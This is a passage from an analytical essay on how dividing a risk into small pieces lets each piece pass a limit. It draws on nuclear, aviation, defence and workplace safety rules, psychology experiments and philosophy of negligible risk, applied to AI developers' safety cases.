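| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Considers it only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 10⁻⁴ |
| More than 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) | Would not normally consider it |

A second set of limits, ten times lower, applies to accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby can be protected. Operators choose whether to use the guide. The NRC calls the boundaries between the bands "indicative" because the estimates are too uncertain for exact cutoffs.

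These bands would be easy to exploit if the NRC looked at each change alone. For example, the operator of a plant with a core-damage frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year might want to make ten changes that each add 9 × 10⁻⁷. Each change falls in the lowest band, but together they add 9 × 10⁻⁶, near the top of the middle band, where the operator would have to show that the plant's total is acceptable. Twelve such changes would add 1.08 × 10⁻⁵, which the NRC would not normally consider as one request, but each would pass if submitted and judged separately.

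To prevent this, the guide requires the decision process to "track and consider" the cumulative effect of changes. Ideally, the operator's risk model already includes every earlier change. If it doesn't, the operator should submit the calculated effect of each missing change that it has asked the NRC to approve. The NRC also wants evidence that the operator uses risk analysis to reduce risk, not just to justify one increase after another.

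But the guide sets no numerical limit on the cumulative increase. Once a change is in the model, it becomes part of the baseline for measuring the next one. The plant in the example could make 55 changes that each added 9 × 10⁻⁷, almost doubling its core-damage frequency, before the total reached 10⁻⁴. Even then, the guide doesn't automatically bar changes in the lowest band, though it tells the operator to look for reductions if the total may be "considerably higher" than 10⁻⁴. The series would be stopped earlier only if NRC staff noticed the trend and objected.

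#### Combined requests

The NRC also lets operators submit several changes together, so that a decrease in risk from one can offset an increase from another, much as a factory can offset emissions within one project. If any change in the package increases risk, the operator must quantify the contribution of every change and assess the changes both individually and together. The changes should normally be related, although the guide doesn't rule out unrelated ones.

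The guide also limits which changes in risk an operator can trade against each other. The operator should not offset an increase in risk from fairly likely events, such as a ruptured steam-generator tube, with an improvement that helps only in unlikely events, such as earthquakes. A package of changes should not create a significant new route to an accident, even if it lowers the total risk. An operator that later alters one part of an approved package has to consider whether the rest is still acceptable. Otherwise, an operator could get an increase in risk approved by pairing it with an improvement, and then drop the improvement.

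Adding up the calculated increases can still miss some of the risk. The NRC's main concern when changes are put into practice is that many small relaxations across a large class of equipment might cause more failures than predicted, including failures with a shared cause. For instance, if a plant tests hundreds of valves less often, the same undetected fault could develop in many of them. The guide therefore calls for monitoring after approval, and for introducing changes more slowly when their effects are uncertain.

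#### The 2026 proposal

Existing rules let nuclear plants make minor changes without prior approval from the NRC. In July 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed letting operators use a risk model to show that a change qualifies because it increases risk no more than minimally. A single change would have to add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year to the core-damage frequency, and the plant's total would have to stay below 10⁻⁴ a year, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026).

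None of the ten changes in the example would qualify, since each adds 9 × 10⁻⁷. If the operator could divide each into two equal parts, all twenty would be under the limit, and the total increase would be the same. The proposal is stricter than the 1.174 guide in one respect, because the limit on the plant's total applies even to the smallest changes. Operators must also preserve safety margins and backup layers of protection, but NRC staff would no longer check in advance each judgement that a change does so. The advisory committee, which supports the proposal overall, recommended that early audits focus on whether operators were making these judgements properly.

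The proposal was apparently still pending in late October 2026, when the NRC finalised a different rule under the same presidential order. gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, described that rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order.

### What each design needs

The three designs depend on different judgements, and would treat the twelve lines of the biological example differently:

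| Design | Common unit | Main judgement | Twelve lines of 0.05% against a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summing fractions | Share of a threshold | What belongs in the same sum | Fail, with a sum of 6 |
| Merging related pieces | Tons of one pollutant a year | Which pieces belong together | Fail only if a reviewer merges at least three lines |
| Running total | Core-damage frequency a year | What the baseline includes | Fail at the third line, if the limit applies to the total |

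When every line has the same limit, summing fractions is equivalent to limiting the total risk. Summing is more useful when the limits differ, but then someone other than the regulated company must set them, because a company that sets its own could raise a limit instead of splitting a line. The method also needs a rule for items that fit several categories, such as the one in Seveso III.

Merging works best when a company has split up something that was clearly a single thing. It is less suited to harms that add up whether or not their causes are related, as when two unrelated production lines emit nitrogen oxides into the same air. The rule doesn't settle whether to treat the twelve biological lines as unrelated, because they involve different people and different agents, or to merge them, because they all involve the same AI model, and either choice could be defended.

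A running total suits anything that changes in steps, including an AI model that its developer keeps replacing. It needs a complete record and a fixed starting point. It also needs estimates that stay comparable over time, because a new risk model can change the total even when nothing in the plant has changed.

All three rules need a common unit, including the one that merges projects, because the regulator still has to add up their emissions. Chemicals can be weighed and emissions can often be measured, although a permit for a new project relies on forecasts. Core-damage frequency comes from a model of accidents that have mostly never happened, and the NRC warns that analysts may treat some hazards more cautiously than others, which distorts the sum. The guide also says that the risk from anything left out of the model is difficult, perhaps impossible, to determine.

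An estimate of catastrophic risk from AI most resembles the nuclear figure, but is based on much less operating experience. A developer could still add up rough annual probabilities and state how uncertain they are, but could not add up verbal ratings.

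## Engineering safety names the problem: aircraft failures, hazard lists and "accident splitting"

Nuclear analysts add up the risks of separate accident sequences to get one figure for the plant. Civil aviation regulators instead started, in the 1960s, with a limit for the whole aircraft and divided it among the ways its systems could fail. Manufacturers still design to these smaller limits, but an aircraft can meet every one of them and still exceed the original limit.

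### One in a billion per flight hour

The figures go back to Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that hazards in the design of an aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, and reasoned that accidents of this kind should be rarer still in a new design:

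10⁻⁶ × 10% = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

This limit covered all catastrophic failure conditions together. A failure condition is the effect that one or more failures have on the aircraft and the people in it. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. To check the total, the regulators would have needed a probability for every hazard, which they found "somewhat impractical". They assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

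10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Nobody had counted the hundred conditions. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), a group of European regulators, later used the same derivation. Its *System Design and Analysis* describes the number as assumed "arbitrarily", because nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets the total before analysing all its systems together. It also gives the number as "about 100", whereas the British assumption was a maximum. The aircraft could exceed the total if a hundred is a rough guess that is too low, rather than a true maximum.

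Suppose an airliner has 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. All 300 pass, but their total is 3 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. A fleet that flies ten million hours a year could then expect three catastrophic accidents a year, instead of the one expected at a total of 10⁻⁷. To keep the total at 10⁻⁷, the limit for each condition would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the limit doesn't change with the number of conditions.

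The permitted total may be even higher, because the FAA accepts a calculated probability of up to three times the limit as "on the order of" the limit. With 300 conditions at 3 × 10⁻⁹ each, the total would be 9 × 10⁻⁷, nearly the rate that the British regulators started from for severe accidents of all kinds. This is a worst case, since a real aircraft will have many conditions far below the limit.

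The current guidance mentions the hundred conditions only as history, in an appendix. A manufacturer following it must show that each catastrophic condition is extremely improbable, that no single failure can cause one, and that it has dealt with significant failures that could stay hidden. None of these requirements limits the number of conditions or their total probability. The FAA says its figures are not accident-rate goals. It has kept them since Concorde because aircraft designed under the whole set of rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

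That is a good defence. A service record reflects the aircraft's total risk, including conditions that nobody listed. The rule against single failures also applies however improbable the failure is, and a manufacturer can't rely on a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience suggests the condition can occur.

Splitting is also harder because a failure condition is defined by its effect, not its cause. An aircraft might lose all pitch control through a software error, a loss of electrical power or leaks in every hydraulic system. Engineers often analyse such a condition with a fault tree, a diagram that traces the effect back to its causes. All the causes share one limit of 10⁻⁹, so listing twenty instead of ten doesn't increase the total risk allowed. An engineer could still try to split the effect, for example by listing loss of pitch control on take-off and on landing as two conditions. An AI developer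 could copy the rule against single failures, or define its lines by their effects, but it has no comparable service record.

Separate conditions can also share a cause. The FAA warns that engineers often assume that failures are independent when they are not, and recommends three studies to check this assumption. One examines the aircraft by location instead of by system, to find equipment whose failure would be tolerable alone but could damage nearby equipment. Another covers outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and the third covers mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance that could defeat several systems at once. Each study divides the aircraft differently from the original list, so it can find dangers that the list missed because they involve more than one entry.

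The training company Sofema Aviation Services (2024) still teaches the derivation, including the arbitrary figure of a hundred failure conditions. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the EU's aviation safety agency plans to apply the 10⁻⁹ limit to aircraft it was not meant for, namely some electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas. The federation describes the hundred conditions as an assumption about a typical large aircraft. A small air taxi might have far fewer, which would make its total permitted risk lower than an airliner's, or it might have more if it depends on many motors and computers working together.

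### Hazard lists without a total

Many hazard lists are made without an overall risk limit. Clemens (2000), a system safety engineer at the American company Sverdrup Technology, described how analysts usually produce them. They find hazards one at a time, through inspections, checklists and reports of near misses. They describe each hazard by its source, mechanism and outcome, such as inert gas that leaks, displaces the oxygen in a confined space and asphyxiates a worker. Then they judge the severity and likelihood of the worst credible outcome and look up the risk in a matrix. If the risk exceeds the tolerable level, the team adds safeguards until it no longer does. Safety codes take the same approach, with guardrails for high platforms and ear protection for loud noise.

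No one looks at the system as a whole. Clemens illustrates this by representing each hazard's risk as a bar. The analyst sees the bars side by side and checks the height of each, but the system's risk is roughly the total length of the bars laid end to end. The manager who decides whether to accept the risk doesn't see that total either, and may conclude that the system is acceptable because every hazard on the list is.

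Adding the risks together also changes where a team should spend its money. Equal reductions in any two threats lower the total equally, so the team should buy the cheapest reductions first. Eliminating a small threat may cost less than reducing a large one that exceeds the per-threat limit. A per-threat limit instead directs spending to the threats that exceed it and gives no reason to reduce the others.

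Clemens also warns against distrusting a hazard list because it is long. A long list may contain only trivial hazards, while a short one may contain a few grave ones. The lists may also differ in length because one analyst was thorough and the other careless, in which case the better analysis makes the system it covers look more dangerous.

A rule that adds up the listed risks has a milder form of the same problem, because the sum rises when a team discovers a hazard that was there all along, even though the system is no more dangerous. An AI developer can reduce this effect by including a residual line, which estimates the risk from unlisted pathways. When someone finds a new pathway, some of its risk then moves out of the residual line instead of being added to the total.

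### The wheel and the studs

Under the heading "Opportunity for deceit", Clemens explains how an analyst could hide a hazard that fails. His example is a vehicle that might lose a front wheel at highway speed. The analyst has to count every credible way of losing the wheel, and for a vehicle meant for rough use the risk may come out unacceptably high. The honest responses are to redesign the vehicle or restrict it to lighter duty. The dishonest one is to repeat the analysis at the level of individual parts, such as the threaded studs that hold the wheel on:

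| | Analysis of the wheel | Analysis of one stud |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The wheel comes off at highway speed | The stud's threads fail to hold the nut |
| Mechanism | The driver can't steer | The load shifts to the other studs |
| Outcome | Fatal crash | Extra stress that the other studs can bear |
| What the probability covers | Every credible way of losing the wheel | One way for one stud to fail |

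The narrower description covers only one of the many causes of a lost wheel, so it accounts for less of the probability of a fatal crash. It also lowers the stated severity, because the worst credible outcome of one failed stud is some extra stress on the others, which the analyst can rate as minor. If the analyst does the same for every other part, the list will no longer include the loss of the wheel.

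This makes the stud list worse than the twelve lines of the biological example, which still add up to the original 0.6%. Suppose five studs hold the wheel and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The new list has five lines, each marked "1%, minor". If the studs failed independently, the chance of losing all five in the same year would be one in ten billion, which seems to justify leaving the lost wheel out. But suppose a mechanic tightens all the nuts badly on one vehicle in a thousand, and the wheel later comes off. The chance of losing the wheel is then at least one in a thousand, ten million times higher. Adding up the five lines would not reveal this risk, because none of them includes a fatal crash.

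Clemens's definition of independence misses shared causes. He calls two items independent if neither can cause the other, so two studs that the same mechanic tightened badly count as independent, even though they are likely to fail together.

Splitting a threat into successive steps doesn't help it pass a limit on probability alone, but the stud example shows that it can help if the analyst also gives each step a lower severity. An AI developer could do this by replacing "a novice uses the model to make a biological weapon" with steps such as "the model helps a novice understand a failed experiment". The direct outcome of that step is only that the novice saves some time.

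Clemens argues that it would be easy to do this on purpose and hard to notice, because an analysis of parts often looks more thorough than an analysis of the whole, but he doesn't report any case of it. He advises asking whether the level of detail suits the system's structure, and describing the methods fully enough for an independent reviewer to judge how thorough the work was. He gives no rule for finding the right level. A fault tree starts from the fatal crash and works down, which at least keeps the crash in the analysis, although later experiments have shown that people also misjudge what a fault tree leaves out.

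### "Accident splitting"

The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance on risk matrices uses "accident splitting" to mean "defining one safety issue as two or more different accidents", each of which then appears to have a lower risk. The ministry's definition doesn't depend on motive, whereas Clemens was writing about "artful deceit". Since the ministry recognises no single correct level of detail, a reviewer can't reject a list merely for being too fine, and has to show that the division changed the verdict.

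In defence projects, accident splitting can change who decides whether to accept a risk. The ministry uses matrices to set how senior the manager who reviews and accepts each risk must be. One example matrix, from an older defence standard, sorts accidents into classes from A, the most serious, to D. A catastrophic accident with a "remote" likelihood is in class B. If an analyst describes it as ten accidents, each a tenth as likely, they typically fall one band to "improbable", which puts them in class C. If the original accident was near the bottom of its band, splitting it in two would be enough. A less senior manager could then accept every part of a risk that a more senior one should have reviewed.

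That matrix limits how much an analyst can gain by splitting alone. A catastrophic accident stays in class C even if its likelihood is "incredible", the lowest band, so further splitting cannot move it to class D. The analyst would also have to lower its severity, as in the stud example. An "incredible" accident that is "critical", one step below catastrophic, is in class D.

Splitting also undermines comparisons between issues within one system, which the ministry considers a good use of matrices. If an analyst lists one threat whole and splits an equally dangerous one into ten parts, the undivided threat will rank above all ten parts and is likely to get attention first.

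### Sharing a risk among workers

An employer can also divide a risk among the people exposed to it. *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment*, a research report for the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), illustrates common mistakes with 26 case studies. The eighth concerns workers who rotate through a hazardous job. Rotation lowers the risk to each worker but doesn't reduce the total time workers spend exposed to the hazard.

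HSE's upper limit for a worker's risk of death is one in 1,000 a year, according to The 61508 Association's *ALARP Framework* (2019). A job that would expose one full-time worker to a risk of four in 1,000 fails this limit. If eight workers share the job equally, each faces a risk of 0.5 in 1,000, which is under the limit, but the chance that the job kills somebody that year is still four in 1,000. Rotation can be a safeguard against noise or vibration, where several small doses may do less harm than one large dose, but it doesn't make an explosion less likely.

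HSE's research report recommends that assessors check each person's risk from all the hazards they face, and each hazard's risk regardless of how long any one person is exposed to it. The check on hazards catches the shared job, while the check on people catches the case where the eight workers rotate through eight such jobs. Each worker's share of each job is then only 0.5 in 1,000, but together the jobs expose every worker to the original four in 1,000.

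The same idea works on the biological example, where the totals for each type of actor and each class of agent all exceed the 0.1% limit. The threat therefore fails both checks, even though all twelve lines pass. But the same threat could pass both checks if an analyst used seven types of actor and seven classes of agent. If the risk were spread evenly, each type and each class would total about 0.086%, while the overall total stayed at 0.6%. Using both checks makes splitting harder, but it doesn't replace a limit on the overall total.

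### When each risk is as low as practicable

British safety law sets limits on risk and also requires employers to reduce risks until they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A risk meets this standard when any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. A company therefore can't stop improving safety just because every hazard on its list is under its limit. But dividing the risk differently can still change whether the company has to reduce it further.

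In *Interpreting ALARP*, Menon, Bloomfield and Clement studied real safety arguments from several industries for the consultancy Adelard. They found that companies commonly claim that a whole system is ALARP because the risk from each hazard is ALARP, typically without explaining why this follows. The paper lists six situations in which it doesn't follow.

The case most relevant to splitting is a safeguard that helps against several hazards at once. Suppose a safeguard costs £6 million and would reduce each of twelve risks by an amount worth £1 million. The company may refuse any safeguard that costs more than three times its benefit. If it considers the risks one at a time, the safeguard costs six times its benefit for each risk, so the company can refuse it every time. If it considers them together, the safeguard brings £12 million of benefit for £6 million, and the company has to buy it.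 Menon and colleagues give the real example of software tools that check code for faults, which may be worth buying for several systems but not for one. Many AI safeguards also help against several threats. For instance, protecting a model from theft helps against every group that might steal it.

Two of the other situations involve safeguards that interfere with each other. A measure against fire on a submarine may increase the risk of drowning. A human operator may be able to handle any one of several emergencies but not all of them at once, so a safety case that relies on the operator's attention for each emergency counts the same attention several times. The remaining three are hazards missing from the list, hazards that overlap so that the analyst counts some risk twice, and links between systems that let them fail together.

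Responsibility can be divided as well as risk. Menon and colleagues describe a military system in which one team is responsible for training and another for operations. More realistic training, for example in the dark, is more dangerous for trainees but may save more lives in operations. On its own, the training is not ALARP, because the team could make it safer by training only in daylight. If the two teams know about each other's risks, they can agree to accept more danger in training to lower the total risk. But if each team has to justify its own part in isolation, each may push risk onto the other without noticing, and nobody works out the overall danger to personnel. Separate claims of this kind are fairly common when armed forces buy complex systems.

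The paper recommends that anyone who claims a system's risk is ALARP should also justify how they divided that risk into individual risks, by showing that the division leaves nothing out, counts nothing twice and accounts for risks that affect each other. This puts the burden on the company, which is fair because the company chose the division. Assessing the justification still requires judgement, since an analyst can usually find a respectable reason for any division.

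### Targets for single scenarios

The 61508 Association, a British group that publishes guidance on industrial safety, deals with the problem in chemical and other process plants. HSE regards a worker's annual risk of death as "broadly acceptable" at about one in a million, roughly the risk in an office job. The association points out that ten scenarios with a risk of one in 100,000 each give the worker a total risk of one in 10,000, and so do a hundred scenarios with a risk of one in a million each. That total is a hundred times the broadly acceptable level, but in the second case every scenario looks broadly acceptable by itself. The association calls the choice between the two descriptions "quite arbitrary" and warns that somebody could manipulate scenarios until they all look acceptable "with no change in reality".

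Engineers designing one valve or alarm still need targets for single scenarios, because they can't recalculate a worker's total risk at every step. The 61508 Association wants companies to derive these targets from the overall one, justify them in context, and apply them in addition to it. Companies should also specify which risks each target covers and calculate the risk over the same range. Otherwise they might compare the risk from one scenario with a limit meant for all of them, or the total risk with a limit meant for one.

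For example, a company that tolerates a total risk of three in 100,000 a year could allow each of ten groups of scenarios three in a million. If it later finds an eleventh group, it has to take that group's allowance from the other ten. The aviation authorities also derived their small limit by dividing a large one, but they fixed the number of shares at a hundred. The association's approach keeps the overall limit in force, so adding up the results would reveal a mistake in the number of shares. The association also recommends estimating the likelihood of a hazardous event by adding up the likelihoods of all the scenarios that could lead to it, and separating similar events only where this helps to model the effect on different groups of people.

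The overall limit covers the risk to each individual. HSE has separate limits for accidents that kill several people at once, and applies them to one event at a time, apparently without requiring the events to be added together. The association finds this "disconcerting to some extent", since a site with more such events is clearly more dangerous. It accepts two partial answers. The limit on each person's total risk applies at the same time, and a larger site with more staff can reasonably expect more deaths overall. Neither answer would help much with AI, because the catastrophes in an AI safety case would kill many people at once and a single model can expose most of the population to all of them.

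## Why the choice of pieces changes the judgement: experiments and arguments since 1978

The examples so far assumed that the biological threat's risk still adds up to 0.6% after an analyst divides it into twelve lines. That is true if somebody works out the total first and then shares it among the lines. But analysts without accident statistics often have to estimate each line by judgement, and psychologists have found that such estimates depend on how the problem is divided.

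### The car that wouldn't start

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published *Fault trees*, which reported experiments on how people read these diagrams. They showed college students a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. Six branches covered the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, and each listed specific causes, such as corroded battery terminals. A seventh was labelled "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start and estimated how many of the delays each branch had caused.

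Two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches missing. Their instructions warned that the branches shown probably didn't cover everything. Anyone who noticed the gap should have moved the missing branches' share into "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results, along with those for professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average:

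| Group | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share implied by the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students, without starting, ignition and mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

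Students with the full tree blamed starting, ignition and mischief for 39 of every 100 failures. When those branches were missing, "all other problems" grew by only about 6 per 100. The rest went to the branches still on the page, so the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. The mechanics did better but moved only about 16 of the missing 38 to "all other problems". The groups of mechanics were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were likewise less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

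Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may not think of the missing causes. They may think of a cause but be unsure where it belongs, and put it under a branch they can see. Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The last explanation would apply to anyone who reads a safety case and assumes the developer has listed the main threats.

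The students were dividing up exactly 100 failures, so they couldn't change the total. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged a car less likely to fail to start. A short list can therefore make a whole system look safer. A residual line in a safety case is much like "all other problems", so analysts probably tend to set it too low.

These experiments compared people's estimates with those of others who saw the full tree, not with repair records. The results show that the estimates were inconsistent, but not that the full tree led to accurate ones.

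### Describing an event in more detail

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

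P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking A into specific parts brings to mind evidence that the general description didn't, which increases support for A and raises its judged probability. Unpacking B lowers A's judged probability. When people judge the parts one at a time, their probabilities usually add up to more than the probability they give the whole, although their probabilities for two complementary events still add up to 100%.

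The car experiment fits this well. In the first pruned tree, "all other problems" covered the same failures as four branches of the full tree. Students gave those failures 14.0% under the single label and 46.8% when the tree listed the four branches separately. For mechanics, the figure roughly doubled.

*Support Theory* reports that the effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities. That is a reason to ask analysts "how many times in 100?", but doing so won't eliminate the effect, which was still large when people estimated frequencies in the car experiment.

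In the 1978 experiments, adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches changed people's perceptions only slightly, but showing one branch as two separate branches made it seem more important. By analogy, an analyst might raise the estimate for a threat by giving each of its parts a separate line, but barely change it by writing a longer description.

### Drifting towards equal shares

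Craig Fox and Robert Clemen reported a related bias in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). People's probability estimates lean towards equal shares for whatever events are on the list. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving each event the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know.

An earlier study by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich (2003) shows that rewording a question can be enough to change the judgement. Asking for the probability that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities (it will or it won't), while asking for the probability that the hottest day next week will be Sunday suggests seven. The event is the same, but somebody who knows nothing about the weather might answer 1/2 to the first question and 1/7 to the second.

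Ding and Feldman collected the original results in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*. Among people who got questions of the second kind, 49% gave the equal-share answer that the wording suggested, such as 1/7, compared with 19% of those who got the first kind. The effect also appeared when people had some relevant information. Participants who read part of a job candidate's recommendation letter gave the candidate a median 40% chance of success under a two-way wording, and 23% under a wording that suggested a larger field of candidates.

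Ding and Feldman then repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans online. They call the replication mostly successful, but the effects were weaker. They found no consistent support for the effect on one of the three questions in the first study, or in the study where people chose between two options with real rewards. In the original version of that study, 23% had chosen the riskier option under one wording and 11% under the other. So there is better evidence that lists affect stated probabilities than that they affect decisions.

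*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that asking for a range instead of a single figure doesn't remove the bias. Clemen and a colleague later looked for a procedure that would reduce it. Their paper, *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, treats an estimate as a weighted mixture of the evidence for an event and an equal share of the probability.

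That model makes it easy to see what splitting does. Suppose an analyst shares out a model's total risk among four threats, and the evidence supports giving 10% of it to biological attacks. The analyst puts 70% of the weight on the evidence and, without realising it, 30% on equal shares:

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 25% = 14.5%

Now suppose the list divides the biological threat into twelve lines and leaves the other three threats whole. With fifteen lines, an equal share is about 6.7%. Each biological line gets only about 2.6%, but together they get 31%, which makes the threat as a whole look twice as big as before.

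The bias can also make a threat look smaller when an analyst divides the other threats more finely. If the list keeps the biological threat whole and divides the other three into 39 lines, an equal share is 2.5% and the biological estimate falls to 7.75%.

### Smaller lines, larger totals

These findings affect the arithmetic of splitting, because estimating the parts separately can raise the total. Suppose experts put the undivided biological threat at 0.6% a year, and estimating twelve lines separately raises the sum by half, to 0.9%. The lines then average 0.075% each and pass the 0.1% limit, but their sum is nine times that limit, up from six times for the undivided threat. The split has made the per-threat limit easier to meet and a limit on the total harder to meet.

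The bias could cancel the gain from splitting. The average line would fail if the sum more than doubled, and the students' estimate for "all other problems" more than tripled when the tree listed those problems separately. I wouldn't rely on that comparison, though.

"All other problems" is an unusually vague label, and experts who had just estimated a threat at 0.6% would probably notice if its parts added up to 2%. An analyst could also split the threat into more parts.

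Clemens warned against distrusting a hazard list just because it is long, and the experiments give another reason not to. People tend to forget what a list leaves out, so a developer who wanted a low total risk estimate would often do better with a short list and a vague entry for everything else.

### Ignoring small risks

Philosophers have debated the *de minimis* principle, which goes further than a per-threat limit because it allows a decision-maker to ignore a sufficiently small risk altogether. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, distinguish ignoring a risk from accepting it. A patient who accepts a high risk of side effects because a medicine works well has still taken that risk into account.

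The first difficulty is where to put the cut-off below which a risk can be ignored. In 2002 the philosopher Martin Peterson rejected three answers. A fixed number is arbitrary, because nobody can explain why one should ignore a lifetime risk of one in a million but not a very slightly larger one. Comparing a risk with natural risks doesn't work, because some natural risks, such as radon, are serious. Ignoring whatever is undetectable doesn't work either, because an extra 0.5% chance of death from a disease can be detected if the disease is otherwise unknown, but not if 10% of people already die of it.

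Peterson settled on a vague limit, with some risks clearly below it, such as a lifetime risk of one in a trillion. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that whether a risk that small is below the limit depends on how many people bear it. In an imaginary population of 10²⁰, a one-in-a-trillion risk of death for each person would mean a hundred million expected deaths.

A deeper problem is that division can allow a certain death to be ignored. Suppose a factory releases a chemical that will kill exactly one of the two million people nearby, each equally likely to be the victim, and the factory may ignore any risk below a cut-off of one in a million. Each resident's chance of dying is one in two million, so the factory may ignore the risk to every one of them, and together those risks cover every way the death could happen. Lowering the cut-off doesn't help, because the same thing happens in a large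 enough population.

Lundgren and Stefánsson turn this into a dilemma. If people apply the principle locally, to small groups, they can end up ignoring a certain death. If they apply it globally, to the whole population over time, they avoid that result, but a regulator assessing one chemical would then have to consider its long-run effects and the other chemicals people are likely to introduce later, which no regulator can do. If the decision-maker may choose between the two levels, the same risk can be both negligible and not negligible.

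This also weakens the most practical case for the principle. The legal scholar Matthew Adler suggested in 2007 that a cut-off might be justified because it saves time and effort for decision-makers with limited capacities, though he didn't defend any particular version. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that a cut-off saves little effort if using it properly requires a global analysis first.

They have a separate objection to ignoring small risks completely. Suppose two paints for a playground are identical except that one carries a tiny risk of cancer. Someone who ignores that risk has to call the paints equally good, even though the one without the cancer risk is plainly better.

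### Replies, and what they cost

Giving up the principle also causes a problem. If no probability is too small to count, a stranger can promise an absurdly large reward in exchange for money, and a large enough reward will outweigh any doubt that the stranger can deliver it. Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every way of handling such cases has some unwelcome consequence. Several philosophers have therefore tried to repair the principle.

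One repair is to apply the cut-off to the group's risk instead of each person's. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, imagines someone firing a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will probably hit somebody. Kosonen concludes that the shot is worse overall, even though it is better for each person once they ignore their own tiny risk. Accepting this means giving up the attractive principle that whatever is better for everyone is better overall.

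Another fix is to group outcomes by how good or bad they are. In the factory example, if each possible death is equally bad, the two million outcomes become one outcome with a probability of 100%. But grouping fails when every outcome has a different value. Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some enormous number. The game is clearly worth playing, yet each payout is too unlikely to count. One could cap the total probability that a player may ignore, but Pruss objects that this doesn't determine which payouts to ignore.

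Kosonen also considers ignoring improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and one ignores any state with a probability below 2%. There are three gambles:

- A pays $1,000 on 1 or 2, and nothing otherwise.
- B always pays $10.
- C pays $1,000 on 1, and $1 otherwise.

A beats B because the numbers 1 and 2 together form a single state with a probability of 2%, which is above the cut-off. B beats C because C's big prize has only a 1% chance, which is below it. But C beats A. These two gambles pay differently on 2, so comparing them requires separating 1 from 2, and each number alone falls below the cut-off. A's 2% chance of $1,000 is therefore ignored, and the preferences form a cycle. Dividing the states once for all three gambles avoids the cycle, but then adding C to the menu changes the choice between A and B.

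#### Cutting off the tails

Kosonen's tail discounting avoids this by ranking all the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the tails, the very worst and very best outcomes, which together have a small probability. An online *Summary* of Kosonen's work on the far future gives human extinction as an example of something the method need not ignore. If both better and worse outcomes are likely enough, extinction isn't in either tail.

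Splitting an outcome into equally bad versions doesn't change the ranking, so it can't push that outcome into a tail. The factory can't ignore the death, because every possible outcome includes a death. In Pruss's game, the player drops the lowest and highest payouts and keeps the large middle.

Ignoring the tails violates independence, a standard axiom of decision theory. If someone prefers X to Y, they should still prefer a 50% chance of X to a 50% chance of Y, assuming they get the same thing otherwise. Suppose the cut-off for each tail is 2%, and a gambler prefers a 3% chance of $10,000 to a certain $10. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the gambler gets anything. The chance of $10,000 falls to 1.5%, which is inside the tail and therefore ignored, so the gambler prefers a 50% chance of $10.

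A dealer can exploit this. Before the toss, the gambler pays a cent to swap the big prize for the $10. If the toss goes well, the chance of the big prize is 3% again, and the gambler pays another cent to swap back. Either way, the gambler has paid money and ended up with nothing better than the original gamble. Kosonen considers ways to avoid such traps but concludes that ignoring small probabilities has serious problems as a theory of rational choice.

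Tail discounting also doesn't stop anyone from dividing the decision. Suppose two million decisions each impose an independent one-in-two-million risk of death. In each one, the decision-maker ignores the death because it is in the tail, but the chance that at least one person dies across all of them is about 63%. Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton, who defend ignoring small probabilities, answer a similar objection by saying that people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. Someone then has to decide which choices are similar enough. Kosonen adds that this answer can't be used against the kind of trap the dealer sets.

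#### Changing what counts as negligible

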